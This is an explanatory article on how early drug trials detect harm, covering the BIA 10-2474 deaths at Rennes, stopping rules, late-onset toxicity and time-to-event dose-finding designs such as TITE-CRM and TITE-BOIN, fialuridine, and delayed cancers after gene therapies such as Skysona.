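For 50 mg a day, A is 62 mg with a half-life of 10 hours and 77 mg with a half-life of 16 hours. It reaches 100 mg, the amount already tested as a single dose, only when the half-life is 24 hours. Bird and colleagues, who wrote before BIAL published its data, used the same limit and said that 50 mg a day would be hard to justify unless the half-life was known to be at most about a day. The published half-lives meet that condition, even at the longer estimate of 16 hours.

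Waiting for the 20 mg results would probably not have changed the decision, because exposure on the tenth day rose roughly in proportion to the dose, increasing 2.1-fold when the dose doubled from 10 to 20 mg. Rocha and colleagues agree that future trials should have these results before the next step, but they deny that an unexpected change in blood levels caused the harm. Their averages are consistent with that view, but the committee warned that averages from six people can hide one or two who clear the drug unusually slowly.

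### Four severe reactions

The protocol's guideline was to halt escalation if at least four people in a cohort had severe drug-related reactions of the same kind. Bird and colleagues point out that the threshold was six people for abnormal laboratory results, vital signs or heart tracings, although only six people in each cohort received the drug.

If a drug caused the same severe reaction in half of the people who took it, four or more of the six would react only 34% of the time, so the trial would have had about a two in three chance of moving to a higher dose. Under the European rule of 2017, one serious reaction that the drug may have caused is enough to stop dosing.

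The written stopping rule might not have applied even to the 50 mg cohort. Trials grade a symptom's intensity (mild, moderate or severe) separately from whether it is "serious", a category that includes events leading to death or a hospital stay. Only two of the cohort's events are graded severe in Rocha and colleagues' table. The symptoms listed for the man who died, slurred speech and feeling drunk, are graded moderate. Biotrial and BIAL stopped because a man was in a coma, apparently not because the written threshold had been met. Rocha and colleagues suggest that future stopping rules take moderate, non-serious reactions into account.

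The rule also had no effect in the earlier cohorts, because they had no severe reactions. At 10 mg a day, two volunteers each had two episodes of blurred vision, which the ANSM committee says lasted 10 to 30 minutes. Bird and colleagues note that the committee's first report had called this double vision, a more specific neurological sign. The safety reviewers judged the episodes unrelated to the drug, and they did not recur at 20 mg. A later scan of one of the two volunteers reportedly showed damage from a stroke, but nobody could date it.

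Side effects of any kind became more common as the daily dose rose. They affected one of six people at 2.5 mg, one of six at 5 mg, three of six at 10 mg and four of six at 20 mg, compared with none of the ten people on placebo. Many were ordinary complaints such as stomach ache, a cold or sciatica, and the pattern is easier to see in hindsight. It would have been a fair reason to avoid a larger dose step than before, even though it gave little reason to predict brain damage.

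More sensitive tests might have found a problem earlier. Biotrial gave the volunteers no memory or reasoning tests in these parts of the trial, although the drug acted on the brain. This omission astonished the committee, which recommended making such tests compulsory for drugs of this kind. It is unclear whether the tests would have detected a problem at 20 mg, or on the third or fourth day at 50 mg.

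### What nobody has explained

The committee ruled out infection and thought a dosing error very unlikely. It also considered a shared genetic trait, but even if 38% of people carried a trait that made them vulnerable, the chance of exactly five carriers among six volunteers would be only about 3%. This left the drug itself as the remaining explanation. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a review of this group of drugs, reports that the American and European regulators reached a similar conclusion, attributing the harm to BIA 10-2474 acting on something other than FAAH.

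Researchers have since identified several other enzymes that the drug affects. *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions*, another review, calls these unintended targets the likely cause of the damage. Rocha and colleagues say that nobody has linked any of these enzymes to the volunteers' symptoms, and call the harm "fundamentally unexplained". Both positions can hold, because the harm can be specific to this drug even if nobody knows which target was responsible.

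The single 100 mg doses are the hardest to explain, because they produced higher peak blood levels than 50 mg a day but did no comparable harm. The ANSM committee's explanation was that the drug, or some effect of it, gradually built up in the brain. This could happen even if the drug left the blood quickly. FAAH remained more than 90% blocked for at least 72 hours after doses above 2.5 mg, long after most of the drug had left the blood.

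We can calculate what such a build-up would require by assuming that each dose adds to some harmful effect in proportion to its size, and that a fixed share of the effect carries over to the next day.

| Share carried over each day | After one 100 mg dose | After ten 20 mg doses | After five 50 mg doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 97 |
| 80% | 100 | 89 | 168 |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 250 |

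If half the effect carried over from each dose to the next, the effect in the 50 mg cohort would have built up to no more than that of a single 100 mg dose. If 80% carried over, it would have far exceeded the effect in both other groups, and any threshold between 100 and 168 mg would fit the outcome. If nothing faded, the threshold would have to lie between 200 and 250 mg. Nobody has measured such a build-up, and Rocha and colleagues say there is little evidence that the drug accumulates in people or animals.

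In animal tests, four species received very large doses without developing the brain damage seen in the volunteers. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a recent review, notes that some animals died as researchers raised the dose, and that others were weak and unsteady even at doses below the toxic range. The committee examined the same tests and found nothing in them that should have prevented testing in humans. It could not explain why only the humans developed this damage, beyond noting that the drug blocked FAAH in humans at about a tenth of the dose predicted from animals.

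It is also unknown why one volunteer died, four had symptoms but survived, and one had no symptoms, when all six had taken nearly the same amount of the drug. The autopsy findings and some of the blood samples might help to explain this, but the French courts had not released them when Rocha and colleagues published their data.

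## Observation windows and decisions made before they close

At Rennes, the first symptoms appeared on the fifth day of treatment. Some cancer drugs cause severe harm only after months, but most cancer trials base their dose decisions on the DLTs that appear in the first cycle, or round, of treatment. Patients usually go through several cycles. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* gives the usual length of the first cycle as 28 days. The cycles in *Creatinine Clearance Is Associated with Toxicity from Molecularly Targeted Agents* lasted 21 to 35 days, depending on the trial.

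A window of this length suited older chemotherapy, which generally causes DLTs early in treatment. Patients take many newer drugs for much longer. Immunotherapy, for example, stimulates the immune system to attack a tumour, but it may later attack healthy organs too. In 576 melanoma patients treated with the immunotherapy drug nivolumab, the median time to onset ranged from 5 weeks for skin reactions to 15 weeks for kidney reactions.

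### What the first cycle misses

Kanjanapan, Day and colleagues (2019), in *Delayed immune-related adverse events in assessment for dose-limiting toxicity*, reviewed 352 enrolments in 21 early immunotherapy trials at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. They found two dose-limiting toxicities within the trials' observation windows. Another 24 events, in 20 patients, would have counted as dose-limiting if they had happened sooner.

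Kanjanapan and colleagues nevertheless support the usual window. They looked at a broader group of side effects, those that required steroids, hormone replacement or a break in treatment, and found that the risk of a first one was highest in the first four weeks. Many first events still came later, because treatment continued for months. Among patients who had one, the median time to the first was 146 days on a single immunotherapy drug and 32 days on a combination. A better argument for the usual window is that only 5.7% of patients had a late DLT. So few events would seldom change the dose chosen in a trial with a target rate of 20% or 30%.

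Late toxicity was common with bortezomib, a targeted drug for blood cancers. *Case Example of Dose Optimization Using Data From Bortezomib Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2016) pools data from 481 patients in 14 trials. Of the patients who had a DLT, 46% had their first one after the first cycle. Of the dose reductions and discontinuations due to toxicity, 88% also came after the first cycle. At the approved dose, the estimated risk of a DLT at some point in treatment was above 50%, compared with the usual ceiling of 20% to 33%.

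*Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) cites a review by Postel-Vinay and colleagues of 445 patients in 36 early trials. In that review, 57% of the severe side effects came after the first cycle, and half of the patients had their worst side effect after it.

Late toxicity occurs with chemotherapy as well as with newer drugs. Welsh, Spicer and Sarker (2018), in *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials*, studied 127 patients in 15 trials at a UK centre. Among patients with grade 3 (severe) side effects, 58% of those on chemotherapy combinations and 60% of those on targeted drugs had the first one after cycle 1. Yet patients on chemotherapy had an average of 4.7 side effects of any grade in the first cycle, compared with 3.8 in the next five combined. Having many side effects in the first cycle can therefore give the impression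 that the most severe ones have already occurred.

Because investigators define the MTD by the DLT rate within the window, a longer window can change the MTD. Take a dose with a 30% risk of a DLT in the first cycle. Barnett and colleagues assume in their simulations that the risk in each cycle, for patients who have not yet had a DLT, is a third of the risk in the cycle before. The risk over three cycles is then

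0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.39.

If the risk stays at 30% in every cycle, the total risk over three cycles is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. These two drugs look the same in a trial that counts only the first cycle.

### Why teams can't simply wait longer

Biard, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *A simulation study of approaches for handling disease progression*, describe a sarcoma trial at Columbia University with an eight-week observation window. If such a trial enrolled one patient a week in cohorts of three, never paused and had no DLTs, three patients would still be in the window at the first dose decision, six at the second and seven at each later one. With a four-week window, only three would still be in the window at each decision. Hawila and Wages (2025), in *Shift Models for Dose-Finding in Ordered Groups with Late-Onset Toxicity*, describe a 15-week window, in which as many as 15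 patients could join before the first patient's outcome is known.

The team can suspend enrolment until the last patient in each cohort completes the window. With eight weeks of follow-up, each cohort would take ten weeks, and the trial would turn away seven of every ten patients who came forward. Zhou and Ji (2020) point out in *Statistical Frameworks for Oncology Dose-Finding Designs with Late-Onset Toxicities* that many of these patients have no other treatment to try and that their disease may be getting worse quickly. In the simulations for *BE-BOIN*, a trial that waited for every result with a three-month window took about 64.5 months.

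Waiting may also fail to produce the result, because doctors usually stop the trial drug when a patient's cancer progresses. Conventional designs then replace the patient. Half of the sarcoma patients could expect their cancer to progress within six weeks on standard treatment, and Biard and colleagues calculate that replacements would have increased the number of patients by 37% to 60%. The patients who completed the window might also have been healthier than average, which would make the drug look safer. For bortezomib, capturing the late toxicities would have required a window of about five cycles, which was longer than the median time to progression.

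A team can instead keep the window short and accept that it will miss some dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise from a trial of the immunotherapy drug camrelizumab, in which investigators could count an event after the first cycle as a DLT if it seemed to result from delayed or cumulative toxicity. This improves the final estimate, but the next cohort may already have started on a higher dose when the event appears.

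The remaining option is to make each decision with incomplete data, giving patients still in the observation window partial weight based on their follow-up so far.

### The continual reassessment method

The 3+3 rule has no place for a partly observed patient, because it counts only DLTs and completed windows. The continual reassessment method (CRM), which O'Quigley and colleagues introduced in 1990, is easier to adapt. The team starts with a guess at the DLT probability for each dose and adjusts the whole curve as results arrive. A common form is

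F(d) = p^exp(a),

where F(d) is the DLT probability at dose d, p is the initial guess for that dose and a is a number the team estimates from the results. When a is 0, the curve matches the guesses. A positive a lowers the risk at every dose, and a negative a raises it.

The team calculates a curve's likelihood, which measures how well it fits the results, by multiplying one term for each patient, F(d) if the patient had a DLT and 1 − F(d) if not. It then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the likelihood with its initial beliefs about the parameter a, and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. Most trials add a rule against skipping untested doses. The estimate uses the results at every dose, whereas 3+3 uses only those from the last three to six patients.

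### Partial credit for partial follow-up

In 2000, Cheung and Chappell published a time-to-event version of the method, TITE-CRM. If the window has length T and a patient has gone for time t without a DLT, that patient's weight is

w = t/T,

and the patient's term in the likelihood is 1 − wF(d) instead of 1 − F(d). The formula assumes that DLTs are spread evenly over the window. A patient halfway through would then have had half of the total risk, so the chance of no DLT so far is 1 − 0.5F(d). A patient who completes the window has a weight of 1, as does a patient who has a DLT at any point.

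Suppose a trial has an eight-week window and a target DLT rate of 30%. The team has followed three patients at the current dose for six, four and two weeks, and none has had a DLT. Their weights are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so together they count as one and a half complete patients.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the team considers only two curves and thinks them equally likely. On the mild curve, the DLT risk is 10% at the current dose and 20% at the next. On the harsh curve, the risks are 40% and 60%. The likelihoods are

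mild: (1 − 0.75 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.857,

harsh: (1 − 0.75 × 0.4) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) × (1 − 0.25 × 0.4) = 0.504.

The probability of the mild curve rises from 50% to 0.857/(0.857 + 0.504), or 63%. Weighting the two curves by their probabilities gives an estimated risk of 21% at the current dose and 35% at the next. Since 35% is closer to the target, the fourth patient receives the higher dose.

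Now suppose that this drug causes DLTs only in the second half of the window, spread evenly from the end of week 4 to the end of week 8. The patient at six weeks is halfway through the risky period, so the correct weight is 0.5. The patients at two and four weeks have not yet been at risk, so the absence of DLTs in them gives no information about the dose, and each should have a weight of 0.

| How the team counts the three patients | Total weight | Probability of the mild curve | Risk at current dose | Risk at next dose | Fourth patient's dose |
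|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 50% | 25% | 40% | Current |
| Correct weights for late DLTs | 0.5 | 54% | 24% | 38% | Current |
| Linear weights | 1.5 | 63% | 21% | 35% | Higher |
| As if all had finished | 3 | 77% | 17% | 29% | Higher |

Linear weights give these patients three times the influence they should have, which is enough to raise the dose. If the harsh curve is correct, there is an 80% chance that none of the three has had a DLT by this point. The fourth patient would then usually receive a dose with a 60% risk.

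If DLTs come early instead, linear weights make the trial more cautious than it needs to be. In both cases the error shrinks with time, because every patient who completes the window reaches a weight of 1. The final MTD estimate can therefore be sound even though some patients received too high a dose. Hawila and Wages keep the linear weights in their own design, noting that they have performed well in most scenarios.

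A trial can escalate quickly before the first DLT appears, even when DLTs are spread evenly over the window. Hawila and Wages show one simulated trial with four doses, a three-month window and a new patient every half month. The fourth patient received the top dose six weeks after the trial began, when nobody had completed the window. The fifth, sixth and seventh patients also received it, and all three had DLTs, the first of which appeared only after the seventh patient had been treated. Two of the three belonged to a more vulnerable group, for whom the top dose was above the MTD.

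### Rolling six and TITE-BOIN

*Shortening the Timeline of Pediatric Phase I Trials* (Skolnik, Barrett and colleagues, 2008) proposed the rolling six design for children's cancer trials. The design needs no toxicity curve and lets up to six patients join the same dose level while earlier results are pending, whereas a 3+3 trial pauses after three. The dose can rise if none of three to six patients has a DLT, or if only one of six does, and it is reduced after two DLTs.

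In 1,000 simulated trials with a new patient every ten days on average, rolling six took 294 days and 3+3 took 350. The two designs averaged almost the same number of DLTs per trial, 3.3 and 3.2. In *The Superiority of the Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2011) explain that the Children's Oncology Group adopted rolling six because its large trials recruit quickly, but consider TITE-CRM the better design for such trials.

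Rolling six doesn't account for how long a pending patient has been followed, so a patient one day from the end of the window counts the same as one who started yesterday. The design also helps less when the window is long. With an eight-week window and one patient enrolling each week, six patients would fill a dose level before the first had finished, and the trial would have to pause anyway.

TITE-BOIN does use the length of follow-up. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Time-to-event Bayesian optimal interval design to accelerate phase I trials*, built it on an earlier design called BOIN, which compares the share of patients with a DLT at the current dose with two boundaries. The team chooses one DLT rate that would clearly be too low and another that would be too high. For a 30% target, common choices are 18% and 42%. The lower boundary is then

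ln(0.82/0.70) / ln[(0.30 × 0.82)/(0.18 × 0.70)] = 0.236,

and a matching formula puts the upper boundary at 0.359. The dose rises if the share is 23.6% or less, falls if it is 35.9% or more, and otherwise stays the same.

TITE-BOIN adds the DLTs it expects among pending patients to those the team has already seen. In simplified form, if p is the DLT risk at the current dose and w is the fraction of the window a patient has completed, the chance of a DLT still to come is

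p(1 − w)/(1 − pw).

If the team takes p as 30%, the three patients at six, four and two weeks have a 10%, 18% and 24% chance of a DLT in the rest of the window. The average is 17%, so the dose would rise. But if DLTs come only in the second half of the window, the true chances are 18%, 30% and 30%. The average is then 26%, and the dose should stay the same. TITE-BOIN in this form therefore has the same weakness as TITE-CRM with linear weights.

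The practical advantage of TITE-BOIN is that the team can work out all the decisions before the trial and print them in a table. *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* describes a kidney cancer trial that used this design with a nine-week window, a first cohort of three and a target toxicity rate of 30%.

### Trial length and overdosing in simulations

According to Yuan and colleagues, TITE-BOIN finds the maximum tolerated dose about as accurately as TITE-CRM and overdoses substantially fewer patients. They add that TITE-CRM raises doses more aggressively, so it is less likely to underdose patients.

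Barnett and colleagues tested both designs, and six others, in simulated trials with up to 30 patients and three six-week cycles of follow-up. A new cohort of three joined at the start of each cycle. They included rolling mTPI2, a descendant of rolling six that combines similar rules with a simple statistical model, but not rolling six itself. The table gives the average trial length in weeks under the stopping rules that such trials normally use.

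| True situation | TITE-CRM | TITE-BOIN | Rolling mTPI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest dose is the MTD | 39 | 33 | 43 |
| Third dose is the MTD, and risk then jumps | 57 | 40 | 92 |
| Fourth dose is the MTD | 52 | 51 | 90 |
| Every dose is too toxic | 32 | 27 | 29 |

TITE-BOIN was the fastest of the three designs in every case. But when every dose was too toxic, it gave many patients the higher doses, which conflicts with the claim that it controls overdosing better. The disagreement comes largely from the settings. Barnett and colleagues tuned each design to choose the correct MTD as often as possible, which for TITE-BOIN meant allowing higher DLT rates before lowering the dose. With the original settings, fewer patients received unsafe doses, but the design found the MTD much less often when it was one of the higher doses. A team that chooses TITE-BOIN for safety therefore needs to check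 its settings by simulation.

A design can find the right dose and still expose many patients to a dangerous one. In one scenario, the first-cycle risk of a DLT was 5% at the third dose and 80% at the fourth. With few stopping rules, TITE-BOIN, rolling mTPI2 and a related design correctly chose the third dose in 83% to 93% of trials. But most of the eight designs gave the fourth dose to about as many patients as the third.

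Patients who leave early make partial data less reliable. Biard and colleagues simulated TITE-CRM trials with 24 patients, five doses and an eight-week window. In one scenario, the trials chose the correct dose 63% of the time and too high a dose 25% of the time when no patient's disease progressed. With a 60% chance of progression within the window and no replacements, the figures were 53% and 34%. Replacing patients whose cancer progressed in the first half of the window, and discarding their data unless an earlier dose decision had used it, brought the figures to 59% and 27% but required six or seven extra patients.

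### What 141 trials reported

Yin and colleagues searched for published trials that used designs of this kind and found 141 up to March 2023. Nearly all were cancer trials. Rolling six accounted for 76 and TITE-CRM for 61, including three that used a modified version. Only one used TITE-BOIN, and its results had not yet been published.

Teams mostly chose TITE-CRM for long windows, with a median of 12 weeks and a range of 3 to 104. The paper reports that 52.5% of the TITE-CRM trials had windows longer than the first cycle in its abstract, but 70.5% in its main text. Both give 6.6% for rolling six. Rolling six has therefore mainly helped trials enrol faster within the usual window, and has done little to catch toxicities that appear after it.

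Of the 61 TITE-CRM trials, 33 used linear weights and nine used others, such as separate weights for acute and chronic toxicities. Most of the trials did not report when their DLTs occurred, so outsiders can't check whether the weights suited the drug. Only five reported enough detail for others to repeat the final analysis, and only one of these reported enough to repeat the interim decisions. Simple rules such as rolling six are easier for others to check, even when they make poorer use of the data. All the published rolling six results included enough detail to repeat the final analysis, and 76% included enough to repeat the interim analyses.

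### Better weights and minimum waits

The correct weight is the share of a drug's DLTs that would normally have appeared by time t. If the risk starts near zero and rises steadily through the window, a patient a third of the way through should count as about one-ninth of a patient who has completed it, not one-third. This timing is hard to learn from the trial itself, because a trial with three DLTs, about the average in the rolling six simulations, gives only three dates to learn from.

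In *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method*, Ameyor, Kubuafor and Baidoo (2026) propose updating the weights as DLTs occur. They assume a general pattern of timing, normally one in which the risk rises through the window, and estimate the rate at each dose from the trial's results. In their simulations, 20% of patients were treated above the MTD, compared with 34% under TITE-CRM, and accuracy in finding the MTD was similar.

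There are two reasons to doubt this result. The simulated DLTs followed the timing pattern that the method assumed, although Ameyor and colleagues report that other assumed patterns worked about as well. The larger problem is that the published formula sets a patient's weight to the chance that a DLT is still to come, so the weight falls as the patient stays well and reaches zero at the end of the window. A patient who finishes without a DLT would then have no influence on the estimate, whereas in TITE-CRM such a patient has full influence. Discarding these good results would make any drug look more toxic and keep doses low, regardless of when its DLTs occurred.

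Another approach keeps the simple weights but requires a minimum amount of follow-up. In *Practical Considerations for Using the TITE-BOIN Design*, Chen, Chen and Zhang (2025) found that some trial protocols using TITE-BOIN set no minimum, while others required complete results from at least two-thirds of patients before the next cohort could join. They generally recommend suspending enrolment if fewer than 51% of the patients at the current dose have a known outcome. They would also suspend it if the design recommends a higher dose and any pending patient has completed less than 25% of the window. With these rules, their simulated trials were about as safe and accurate as trials that waited for every result, and substantially shorter.

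The rules would have stopped the mistaken increase in the example above, because none of the three patients had completed the window. They save more time when patients arrive slowly. In a cohort of three without DLTs, 51% means two patients. With an eight-week window and one patient a week, the second patient finishes in week 9 and the third in week 10, so the rules save one week per cohort. With one patient every four weeks, the next cohort could start in week 12 instead of week 16.

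### The review between cohorts

People still make the final decision. A safety committee may choose a different dose from the one the design recommends after reviewing all the side effects and any signs that the drug is working. Yin and colleagues want trial teams to publish the reasons for such departures. They also suggest giving reviewers a chart with one bar per patient, showing how long the team had followed each patient at each decision.

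Their reconstruction of a pancreatic cancer trial shows why this helps. The trial used TITE-CRM to set the dose of cisplatin, and its plan required at least two patients to complete nine weeks at one level before anyone moved to the next. The fifth patient moved up when only one patient had completed nine weeks. Yin and colleagues suggest the team may have accepted 18 weeks of combined follow-up, the equivalent of two complete patients. Six patients followed for three weeks each also add up to 18 weeks, but that follow-up can't reveal a reaction that begins in week eight. The trial took 75 weeks, and waiting for every patient would have taken 162.

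No trial in the review had a stated plan to revise its DLT outcomes if toxicity appeared late. The European Medicines Agency's 2017 guideline addresses this gap for early trials in general by requiring reviewers to re-examine earlier cohorts at each step (section 8.2.7), but this can't detect a reaction that begins years later.

TITE-CRM automatically updates its risk estimates when a late DLT occurs within the window. In the example with two curves and linear weights, the fourth patient received the higher dose in week 6. Suppose the first patient has a DLT a week later. The probability of the mild curve drops from 63% to 27%, and the estimated risk at the higher dose rises from 35% to 49%. The fifth patient would receive the lower dose, where the estimated risk is now 32%. The fourth patient has already started on the higher dose, but if the treatment runs over several cycles, the team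 can still reduce or withhold that patient's next dose.

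## Harms that appear after the trial has moved on

Withholding the next dose protects a patient only if the harm stops when dosing stops. In 1993, 15 patients took fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, in a trial at the US National Institutes of Health. Seven developed liver failure, which kept getting worse after their last dose. Five of the seven died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

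### Fialuridine

Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA. When the hepatitis B virus copies itself, it takes up the drug and the copying fails. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), treatment in the earlier trials lasted two to four weeks, partly because there were too few animal data to support longer courses. In the last of these trials, 24 patients took one of four doses for 28 days, and the investigators evaluated each dose before testing the next. Side effects were mild. In the three highest dose groups, the amount of virus in the blood fell by 70% to 95%, but it usually rose again after treatment. The investigators therefore planned a 24-week course.

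The new trial used lower doses than some of the earlier ones. Patients took 0.1 or 0.25 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, whereas the first hepatitis B patients had taken 1 mg per kilogram. Duration was the large step, rising from 28 days to 168, a step ratio of 6.

The first ten patients started between 23 March and 21 April. For eight weeks they had only mild side effects, and then nausea and abdominal cramps worsened. On 22 June, the investigators decided to continue for another week, because the virus had become undetectable in six of the ten. Three days later, a man who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier went to hospital with a failing liver, shock and a build-up of lactic acid in his blood. The investigators halted the trial the next day.

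Another patient had no new complaints on the day the trial stopped, and his liver was still working well. His liver failed over the next two weeks, and he died on 16 July. Of the ten patients who had taken the drug for more than two months, seven had severe liver damage and three had mild damage. The other five had taken it for less than a month and had no symptoms.

McKenzie, Fried and colleagues (1995) concluded in *Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine (FIAU)* that the drug had probably damaged mitochondria throughout the body. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have their own DNA. According to the trade publication BioWorld, fialuridine, unlike related drugs such as AZT, can form further bonds after it enters a DNA chain. Researchers suspected that cells then made defective mitochondrial components. This would explain why the harm continued after patients stopped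 taking the drug, since the fialuridine already in their DNA stayed there.

The time spent on the drug may have mattered more than the total dose. One patient took 1,353 mg in 28 days in the first trial and had little more than mild nausea. The man who died on 16 July had taken less in total, 134 mg in the first trial and 628 mg in the second. However, he already had cirrhosis, and two patients are too few to show whether duration mattered more.

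Animal tests did not predict the liver failure. In *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, Peltz and Glenn cite evidence that human mitochondria, unlike those of mice, have a transporter for drugs like fialuridine. Peltz and Glenn later detected the liver damage in mice that carried human liver cells.

### Could the investigators have known sooner?

One of the 24 patients in the 28-day trial died of liver failure four months after his last dose. His gallbladder had been removed in the meantime. The investigators suspected a link to fialuridine and discussed the case with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they did not attribute his death to the drug. The Institute of Medicine now considers his death the first clearly caused by fialuridine. The trial's six-month follow-up recorded the death but did not establish its cause.

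The unusual combination of excess lactic acid, an inflamed pancreas and fat in the liver was more informative than the number of deaths. When it reappeared in June 1993, the investigators recognised it and stopped the trial within a day. Counting deaths would not have helped much. The Institute of Medicine's committee assumed that 2% to 4% of such patients would die each year without the drug, which gives 24 patients a 21% to 38% chance of at least one death in six months.

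An FDA task force wanted future reviewers to treat every adverse event in current and former participants as drug-related. The committee objected that this would ignore other information that might be important. Reviewers following the task force's approach would have been right about the man with the gallbladder operation, but they would also have blamed the drug for deaths better explained by AIDS or other medicines.

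The committee doubted that any of the reforms it considered would have substantially changed the outcome. That seems too pessimistic about its suggestion to ask whether the evidence justifies enrolling many patients at once. The investigators already knew most of these patients from the earlier trial, so they enrolled the first ten in a month, without the usual delay to look for toxicity. If they had started with three of the ten and delayed the rest by 13 weeks, there would have been a 99% chance that at least one of the three would fall severely ill, and the expected number of severe cases would have been 2.1 instead of seven.

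### Leukaemia after gene therapy

A 13-week wait would have been too short to reveal the delayed harms in the first successful gene therapy trials for X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency. Children with this disease inherit a faulty gene and make too few working T cells to fight infections. Doctors in Paris and London took stem cells from patients' bone marrow, used a modified mouse virus to insert a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells to the children.

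*Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* reports that the first five French patients had no significant safety problems in 30 months of follow-up, and that four children in London had none in 29 months. In late 2002 and early 2003, doctors reported leukaemia in two of the French patients, and the French health authority suspended the trials.

Hacein-Bey-Abina, Garrigue and colleagues (2008) reported in *Insertional oncogenesis in 4 patients after retrovirus-mediated gene therapy of SCID-X1* that the treatment had worked in nine of ten French patients, but that four of the nine developed leukaemia 31 to 68 months later. A 30-month observation window would have closed just before the earliest case. A later review, *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches*, reports six leukaemias among the 20 patients in this trial and a second one, 2 to 14 years after treatment.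 One of the six died. Eighteen of the 20 children survived, most with good long-term immune function.

The virus inserted the new gene at different places in different cells. In most of the leukaemias, it landed near LMO2, a gene that can drive T-cell cancer, and a switch in the viral DNA turned LMO2 on. The affected cells also carried other genetic changes. This suggests that cells needed further mutations after the insertion to become cancerous, which would account for the years of delay.

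According to *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2*, researchers had widely discussed the possibility of an inserted virus causing cancer, but nobody had reported a case before these trials. They could not know how often such cancers would occur or how long they would take to appear.

### An approved gene therapy with a late cancer risk

Skysona is a gene therapy for boys with cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the insulation of nerve fibres in the brain. It uses another type of virus to insert a gene into the boy's own stem cells. When the FDA approved it in September 2022, three of the 67 boys in its trials had developed a blood cancer. Half of the boys had been followed for two years or less.

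Duncan, Bledsoe and colleagues investigated the cancers in *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy* (October 2024). Their abstract, as quoted in the online post *cancer rates after gene therapy*, lists seven cases, at 14, 26, 28, 36, 42, 57 and 92 months. Two years of follow-up would have detected one of the seven, and five years would have detected six.

The FDA (2024) announced its own investigation of Skysona in November. The following April, it told the manufacturer to change the prescribing information. By July 2025, ten of 67 treated boys (15%) had been diagnosed with cancer, up to ten years after treatment, and one had died from complications of cancer treatment. Nearly three years after approval, the FDA (2025) restricted Skysona to boys who have no matched donor for a stem cell transplant. More cancers may still appear, so 15% could understate the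 lifetime risk.

Waiting ten years before approval would also have harmed patients. In a comparison in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), an estimated 72% of treated boys were alive without a major disability two years after their symptoms began, compared with 43% of untreated boys. The groups had only 11 and seven boys, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The case for treatment is weaker for boys with a slower form of the disease. Two untreated boys with this form had no symptoms for about ten years, while two of the ten treated boys developed a blood cancer.

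### The rule of three

Rare harms are also easy to miss, even when they appear quickly. Suppose each person has a probability p of suffering a particular harm. The chance that none of n people suffers it is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this, at least one case would have appeared more than 95% of the time. The approximation 3/n, called the rule of three, is too high for very small groups, as the table shows.

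| People treated, with no cases | Rule of three | Exact upper bound | Chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 39% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

Each cohort at Rennes usually had six people on the drug. Even if none of the six reacted, a harm could still affect more than a third of people. The Institute of Medicine's committee warned that most adverse effects go undetected in a typical early trial of 20 to 40 patients. With no cases, the exact upper bound on the rate of harm is 14% for 20 patients and 7% for 40.

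These bounds apply only to harms that could have appeared during the follow-up. In the 28-day fialuridine trial, none of the 24 patients had a severe reaction during treatment, which gives an upper bound of 12% on the rate of such reactions during a four-week course. Severe liver damage later affected 70% of those who took the drug for more than two months, a length of treatment the bound did not cover.

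For a late harm, n should count only the people followed long enough for it to appear. Take a hypothetical side effect of Skysona that never begins in the first two years. Only about 33 of the 67 boys had been followed for longer than that by the time of approval. If none had reported the side effect, the upper bound on its rate would be at least 9%, rather than the 4.5% given by dividing 3 by all 67. The bound would be higher if many of the 33 had only just passed two years. Nobody had been followed for more than 88 months, so the trials could not give an upper bound for harms that begin after that.

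### Long follow-up and limits on early use

Since regulators can't hold back every treatment for a decade, they allow some use while researchers keep following the people already treated. US guidance calls for up to 15 years of follow-up after some gene therapies. The FDA required a 15-year safety study as a condition of approving Skysona. Doctors should check each treated boy's blood count at least every three months for the first 15 years and monitor him for cancer for life.

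Follow-up can lead to earlier treatment of a cancer and inform later patients, but it can't undo the exposure. Joining the Skysona study is voluntary, and harms may go unrecorded in people who move away or stop attending. It also becomes harder over time to tell whether the treatment caused a harm, as it did with the man who died after his gallbladder operation. Even 15 years of follow-up could miss later harms, since the latest leukaemia in the immunodeficiency trials came 14 years after treatment.

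Regulators and investigators can also limit how many people receive a treatment before late results arrive. Suppose a gene therapy causes cancer in 10% of patients, always three years after treatment. The formula for staggered dosing, N = 1/p + L/d, applies here too. If doctors treat 20 patients a year, about 70 will have received the therapy by the time the first cancer appears, and the expected number of cancers among them is seven. If doctors treat five a year, about 25 will have received it, and the expected number is 2.5.

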